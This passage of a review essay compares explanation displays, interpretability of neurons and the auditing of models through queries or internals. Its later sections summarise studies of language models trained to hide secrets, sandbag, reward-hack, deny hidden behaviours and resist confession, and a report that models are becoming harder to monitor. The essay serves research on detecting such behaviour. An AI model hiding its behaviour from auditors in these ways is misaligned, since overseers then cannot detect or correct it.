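Two further experiments help explain why. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than those who did not, but with it there was no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that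 the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. They had also suspected that people were anchoring on their own guesses of the model's prediction, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect recurred in the fourth experiment, which did not ask for such guesses.

This result matters for white-box displays because a complete and accurate view of the internals of a model far simpler than any neural network still made participants worse at catching a large error. But the experiments don't show that black-box displays are better, because the comparison group saw only predictions, without curves or attributions. A crowded SHAP chart could be just as distracting. The internals were also useful to the researchers, who used the large bathroom coefficient to choose apartments that the model would overprice.

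### Dashboards and chatbots

More recent experiments give people several displays at once, or a chatbot to explain them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications. Each person made a decision, saw the model's advice and could then change their answer. One group saw only the advice. A second had a dashboard with partial dependence curves, SHAP values, the smallest change that would flip the decision, the model's decision path and a form for testing edited applications. Two more groups used scripted chatbots that offered the same methods, and one of these chatbots steered people towards the features they had used in their own decisions. The last group could type questions to an agent based on GPT-4, which chose a method and put the results into words.

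| Group | Final accuracy | Agreed with the model | Kept a correct answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Chatbot with steering | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| GPT-4 agent | 63% | 89% | 11% |

The explanations made people agree with the model more often, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. People with explanations also felt the model was easier to understand and predict. But when they had first answered correctly and the model was wrong, they usually gave up their correct answer, especially with the GPT-4 agent. The model was wrong about only three of the ten applications, so each person had at most three chances to resist bad advice. Someone who copied the model every time would have scored 70%, higher than any group's average.

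The main tests found no significant difference between the dashboard and the scripted chatbots, although the abstract describes the chatbots as producing better understanding and higher trust. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on one measure of understanding, which compared the three features people said had influenced their decisions with SHAP's ranking. This measure is imperfect because someone can know which features the model relies on and still consider others more important. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer agent might be better at warning people when the advice looks doubtful.

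Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 34 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 found an improvement and four found no change. In one study, explanations based on similar examples raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnoses rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included both a prediction and an explanation, so the prediction alone could account for the gain.

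It is important to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this by giving participants the two in separate stages. Meta-analyses suggest that people decide better with a prediction and an explanation than with no help, but that the explanation adds little benefit beyond the prediction alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tend to report larger gains. The newer research therefore largely agrees with earlier findings, and adds evidence that more persuasive explanations can make people rely on a model too much.

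### When an AI reads the display

Language models can now read explanations in place of people, which makes experiments much cheaper. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In one test, the models estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 36% of the time without SHAP values and 38% with them, which is not a significant difference.

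Lukassen and colleagues also had the two models turn the SHAP values into readable prose. These explanations did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy on any of the five tasks. In one experiment, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.90 with an explanation written for a different week, and 3.95 with the correct one. The difference between the last two was not significant, so the judges may have gained confidence more from the presence of fluent text than from its content.

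In the last experiment, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the input data, lowering past electricity use in cold weeks and raising it in warm ones. The judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they saw the SHAP values alone, but only 15% when they also read an explanation. The explanations accurately described how the forecasting model had used the false data, which made its forecasts seem reasonable. The experiment had no human participants and used models from 2024 and early 2025, so it is weak evidence about how people or current AI agents would perform.

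AI readers can also make an explanation look better than it is. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, half the items were ones the classifier had misclassified. On several datasets, the language models predicted more than 70% of the outputs without seeing any explanations, when they knew only the task and the class names. The items the classifier got right could account for at most 50 percentage points, so the language models must also have predicted more than 40% of its errors. Apparently they often solved the classification task themselves and made some of the same mistakes.

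Adding explanations raised the scores slightly for three of the four language models tested. Their content sometimes made little difference. On a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the idea of a dentist with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another used words such as "professor" and "faculty", but their average scores were the same. Hiding the class names prevented the language models from simply solving the task, but the best-scoring explanation then revealed only which hidden label stood for which class, and nothing else about the classifier.

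Whether an explanation helps also depends on the reader's ability. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether language models' explanations of their own behaviour helped five other models predict how the explained models would respond to a changed prompt. The ordinary explanations did not help. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weaker reader models but misled stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. The readers in these experiments could not query the models being explained. An AI agent that can do so can test the changed prompt directly instead of relying on an explanation.

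### Why case studies look more favourable

One possible reason is expertise. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But this is a correlation, and there were exceptions. One participant with four years of experience saw nothing wrong in the manipulated charts, while another with two months questioned the jump in income around age 38. A general liking for hard thinking may not matter much. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research group's summary of its own experiment, reports no significant difference in accuracy between people who scored high and low on this trait.

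Knowledge of the particular model may matter more. It helped the researcher who found the disconnected feature with the What-If Tool. Most of the eleven data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study were unfamiliar with the census data and had not built the model. None of these experiments compared people working on their own models with people working on someone else's, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

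The task also matters, because an explanation can improve a decision only if it contains something useful that the person does not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments with this in mind. Explanations helped people detect deceptive texts, which is hard to do unaided. They barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained almost no useful information that the readers lacked. Someone debugging a model has more to learn from a display, because general knowledge is not enough to guess that a program has swapped two measurements.

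A lack of freedom to explore is a less likely explanation for the results. Unlike the survey participants, the eleven data scientists could run their own analyses, but they noticed an average of only 2.5 of the six problems. Users of the loan dashboard could edit applications and see the new predictions, but they still accepted too much bad advice. These sessions were short, however, whereas the data scientists who used Prospector worked with it for four months. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI should test how they learn, which a single session can barely show.

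The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, attributions, counterfactuals and rules all increased clinicians' trust in a model. The data scientists who tried *Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019), an interactive display for GAMs, asked to use it in their own work. These results are compatible with the loan experiment, in which explanations made the model seem easier to understand but did not significantly improve decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that attributes their inconsistent results mainly to differences in how researchers evaluate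 explanations.

A case study also counts as a success if just one person notices a fault, whereas an experiment measures how people do on average. Suppose each analyst has a 4 in 11 chance of questioning a suspicious jump, as in Kaur and colleagues' study. Most analysts working alone would miss it, but if five examined the chart independently, the chance that at least one would question it is 1 − (7/11)⁵, or about 90%. The true figure would probably be lower because real colleagues share assumptions, and someone would still have to follow up by checking the data.

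## Direct comparisons with inspecting a model's internals

An analyst with white-box access can query a model and also study the computations behind its answers. In principle, the extra access cannot make an audit worse, but analysts have limited time, and a misleading internal measurement can take up hours better spent on queries. Several recent experiments have compared white-box and black-box access on the same models.

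### What an analyst can do with the internals

Besides the weights, an analyst can read a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes for one particular input. Suppose an invented loan network computes two intermediate values. The first is 1 for applicants with at least two late payments and 0 for everyone else. The second is 1 for applicants with a rural address. The network then returns

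0.7 − 0.3 × (first value) + 0 × (second value)

Recording the second value shows that the network distinguishes rural applicants from urban ones, which might worry a regulator. But setting it to 0 for a rural applicant leaves the score unchanged, so this network does not use the distinction. Setting the first value to 0 for an applicant with late payments raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7. Changing a value tests whether the information in it affects the outcome, whereas recording it shows only that the information is present.

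In a language model, every word or word fragment has a running list of numbers, which each layer reads and adds to. Many of these additions come from neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation *a*, and adds *a* × *w* to the list, where *w* is the neuron's fixed list of weights. An analyst can look for texts where *a* is large, work out which next words *w* makes more likely, or switch the neuron off by setting *a* to 0. In steering, a related technique, the analyst adds a chosen list of numbers to the running list to push the model towards some behaviour.

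The experiments below use two other tools. The logit lens converts the running list into word predictions before the later layers have acted on it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for one idea. Researchers turned to these dictionaries because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated ideas. In the image network InceptionV1, for example, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

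### How readable current networks are

In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence, some of which he had helped to find. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that on his new account the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape shared by cats and cars. He also found that after ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

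For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. For example, he describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". He sees this as one idea branching out, but a stricter judge might count several.

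Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by examining what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, and the answers are John the Ripper and John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. However, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so understanding one neuron seldom explains an answer.

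In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they evaluated. Given only the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, although the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoders do. If so, analysts may not need to train a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, before inspecting the model.

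A model can be too large to read even if each of its neurons is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or word fragment) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one sentence per neuron, explaining a single token in the largest model would take about 286,000 sentences. AI agents could read and summarize them, but somebody would still have to check the summary. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, whom *Media Monitor* also cites, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

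Internal explanations can also be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. An analyst who tests thousands of neurons runs the same risk. Méloux and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, and even tests that change activations, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Running the same analysis on an untrained network is therefore a useful control.

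### Models that people can read from the start

Both kinds of inspection try to explain an already trained model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models in the first place, such as a short list of rules. She fears that explaining black boxes will perpetuate bad practice and could seriously harm society. She gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where interpretable models could replace them.

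Even the best of Ming and colleagues' rule lists failed to match the model on about 2 decisions in 100. A list that always matched the model could replace it.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and choosing advertisements, where a few errors do little damage. It questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and says that most people never try to build an interpretable model. If so, many organisations that cite a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability have not measured it.

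Training a readable model and a black box, then comparing their errors on the same held-out items, shows how much accuracy the readable one gives up, if any. Sometimes it will be less accurate. If it misjudges 11% of applicants and the black box misjudges 10%, choosing the readable model means 1,000 more errors for every 100,000 applicants. Whether those extra errors are acceptable depends on the faults that a reader would catch. A held-out test cannot count these faults, because flawed data, such as data with swapped measurements, makes a faulty model look accurate. The apartment-price experiments also give reason to doubt that people will catch them, since participants who saw a simple model's coefficients were worse at correcting its largest error.

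Nobody has a readable model for some tasks, such as holding a conversation or writing a program, so Rudin's proposal gives little help to someone who has to audit a chatbot. An organisation can sometimes use an unreadable model for only part of a task. For example, it could use a language model to extract income and late payments from an applicant's documents, then apply a published rule to make the decision. An auditor could check the extracted values against the documents and read the rule. Rudin's proposal is most persuasive for decisions like this one, which depend on a modest number of meaningful features.

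### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Nobody can try every input, so auditors who can only query the model choose inputs by rules of thumb and tend to miss failures with unusual triggers. They can also test only the product as a whole. If a separate filter blocks harmful answers, they cannot tell whether the model underneath would have refused, which matters if somebody copies the model without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass the test without fixing the fault.

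With the weights, an auditor can calculate how to change an input to make a failure more likely, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability it no longer displays comes back. Internal evidence can sometimes support a claim that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. With queries alone, an auditor could only collect examples in which it didn't. If no classifier could work out a user's politics from the chatbot's activations, that would be stronger evidence, because a model cannot adjust its answers to information it does not represent. The strength of this evidence depends on the classifiers, though, since a better one might find what the others missed.

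Outside researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked. Documents describing how a developer collected its data can also suggest what to test. If the people who rated a model's answers all came from one country, an auditor might begin with questions that people in different countries tend to answer differently.

Much of this argument concerns what white-box access makes possible. It is strongest for image models, where methods that use gradients find failures far more easily than search without them. For language models, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks are competitive and that people have written many of the most effective ones. Attacks computed on an open model also often work on a closed one, so an auditor without the weights can gain part of the advantage.

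Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. They stress that black-box results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, because they are observations of that behaviour, and that this access avoids some of the risks of stronger access. They then ask when an auditor needs more access. Researchers can help answer this by hiding something in a model and comparing tools for finding it.

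### Looking for hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and teams who do not know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one such game in 2025, and three of the four teams detected the model's hidden objective, which involved exploiting the way its answers were scored. Four teams are too few to compare methods. If every team had a 75% chance of success regardless of what it had access to, exactly one of the four would fail in 42% of such games. A larger game would also need to give every team the same training data and vary only access to the weights, because the data alone might reveal the objective.

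Another game, which the UK's AI Security Institute described in December 2025, tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. Black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models, which supports Casper and colleagues. The task is hard with outputs alone because a model that cannot solve a problem and one that is sandbagging may return the same wrong answer.

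#### Secrets that models would not tell

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Some versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it, and others answered questions as if they knew the user's gender but claimed not to know it. A version of Llama 3.3 70B obeyed an encoded instruction in its prompt but would not reveal the instruction.

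A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. It received a question and the audited model's reply, sometimes with extra evidence from one of the tools, and guessed the secret. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. A random guess at the gender would be right half the time.

The most effective methods did not use the model's internals. They made the model continue a text the auditor had begun, instead of answering a question in its usual role. On questions that asked directly for the secret, these methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and for the user's gender. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also improved on the plain replies in both cases, but by less. Almost nothing worked on such questions for the secret word, although combining methods or asking in another language helped.

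Cywiński and colleagues explain that the internal tools did less well because a model can refuse a direct question without computing the secret, in which case its activations do not contain it. The models had to use their secrets to answer ordinary questions, and for these questions, internal evidence raised the auditor's success in most settings. As a control, the researchers took the same measurements from the original models, before the secret training. These did not help, except for the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The improvement therefore came from the secrets rather than from the extra text.

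An earlier draft reported much better results for internal tools on the secret-word model. That version of the model was trained only on conversations about the secret, which left unusually strong traces in its activations. The advantage disappeared after Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations. A comparison of tools can therefore depend on a detail of how the model was trained to hide the behaviour.

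Their broad definition of black-box access also covers any method that puts text in and takes text out, including writing part of the model's side of the conversation, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. An auditor with only the public product might therefore be unable to use the best methods in the study. Cywiński and colleagues note that the auditor judged one exchange at a time, so a capable person might have discovered the secrets through a longer conversation without any special tool.

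#### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the auditor more independent and varied how they hid the behaviours. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising everything Anthropic researchers show it. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method that taught it to imitate evasive answers or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and method of discouraging confession, for a total of 56.

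An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten predictions, and an investigation counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent repeated each investigation 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
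| Plain-text openings to continue, written by a second AI | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, set up by a second AI | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Openings for the model's own replies, written by a second AI | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the second AI | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

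The effect of the internal tools depended on how the models had been trained. Among models given the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference for those that had learned from conversations. After the stronger training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The best black-box tools did better than the internal tools even where the internal tools helped most.

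Some of the black-box advantage also came from how the models were trained. Having the model continue plain text exposed the behaviour in more than 80% of investigations of models trained on documents, which are themselves plain text. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that has developed a harmful behaviour by accident.

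Internal tools helped the agent find one behaviour but not another. One model was sceptical about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 investigations. A sparse autoencoder that pointed to regulation raised the number to 8, and a tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14, but two black-box tools raised it to 15. No internal tool helped the agent find a model's habit of praising Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, and this clue led the agent to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations.

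Honesty steering did harm because it made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. Other tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's transcripts caused a similar problem, because agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone and missed behaviours that chat would have revealed.

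The comparison was not quite even, because the tools used different inputs. In the best black-box tools, a second AI wrote varied inputs, and the investigator could give it a hint about what to look for. Three of the five internal tools took their measurements from the same 50 general questions. If a behaviour appears only when someone mentions a particular law, it may not show up in the activations for a general question. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of inputs rather than the kind of access. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that their results come from one base model with deliberately implanted behaviours, and that the tools could improve with further work.

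Access to internals has given a clearer advantage in other studies. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after further training. The agent inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Both approaches need the earlier version of the model, which outside auditors often lack.

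Together, the experiments weaken the view that an audit by queries is bound to be inferior, at least for finding out what a language model does. They test only part of Casper and colleagues' argument. Neither Cywiński and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditors the training data, and the auditors in both studies only had to name a secret or a behaviour, not explain how the model produced it or show that it would not return after a repair.

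### Causes, repairs and costs

Black-box evidence about causes may become scarcer. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one of its tests, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

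If the owner allows it, someone who can only query a model can repair it by training it on the failures they found, then query it again to check whether those failures have stopped. This may leave the cause in place. In the hiring tests, by contrast, Karvonen and Marks changed the activations that carried information about race and gender. An internal repair must still be checked with queries, because only the outputs show whether the decisions have changed and whether the edit has damaged anything else.

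Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap studied public models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge without removing it. A model that still stores a fact can fail the same test as one that has lost it, but a little more training may bring the hidden fact back. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid most of a language model's safety training. Cywiński and colleagues found that queries can sometimes expose hidden knowledge too, but if the queries fail, the auditor cannot be sure that the knowledge is gone.

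Developers have a legitimate reason to refuse access to weights, since a leak could expose trade secrets and let others misuse the model. Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards. An auditor could run internal tests through a remote interface without receiving the weights, or develop the tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Auditors who disclosed confidential information could face penalties under contracts and laws, as financial auditors do. Building a remote interface that is both secure and flexible is still a research problem, because some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

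Tools that inspect a model's internals also take more preparation. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their sparse autoencoder and activation-describing tools in several stages before the agent could use it. Cywiński and colleagues chose their models partly because sparse autoencoders had already been published for them. Neurons can be studied without training a sparse autoencoder, which is one reason to return to them. But unlike a query-based test, a description of a neuron does not carry over to another model.

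| Question or cost | Queries only | Weights and activations | Training data and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model do here? | Observes the answer directly | Adds little for a single input, but can suggest what to ask next | Shows what the right answer should have been, if the records are sound |
| What does it do elsewhere? | Bounds the failure rate for inputs like those sampled; can miss rare triggers | Searches for failures more efficiently; seldom proves that none exist | Shows which kinds of input were rare or missing in training |
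| Why does it do that? | Can rule out a mechanism but cannot confirm one | Can test a cause by changing it; can also produce false explanations | Can trace a fault to the data or the code |
| Will a repair hold? | Shows whether the known failures have stopped | Can show whether the cause is still there | Shows what the developer changed |
| Secrecy | The owner keeps the weights | Risks a leak unless the auditor works remotely or on site | May expose trade secrets or personal records |
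| Skill | Choosing varied inputs and scoring the answers reliably | Specialised tools, filtering and controls against chance findings | Knowledge of the subject and of how the developer prepared the data |
| Portability | The same test runs on any model with the same kind of input and output | Analysts must repeat much of the work for each model | Depends on what each developer records |
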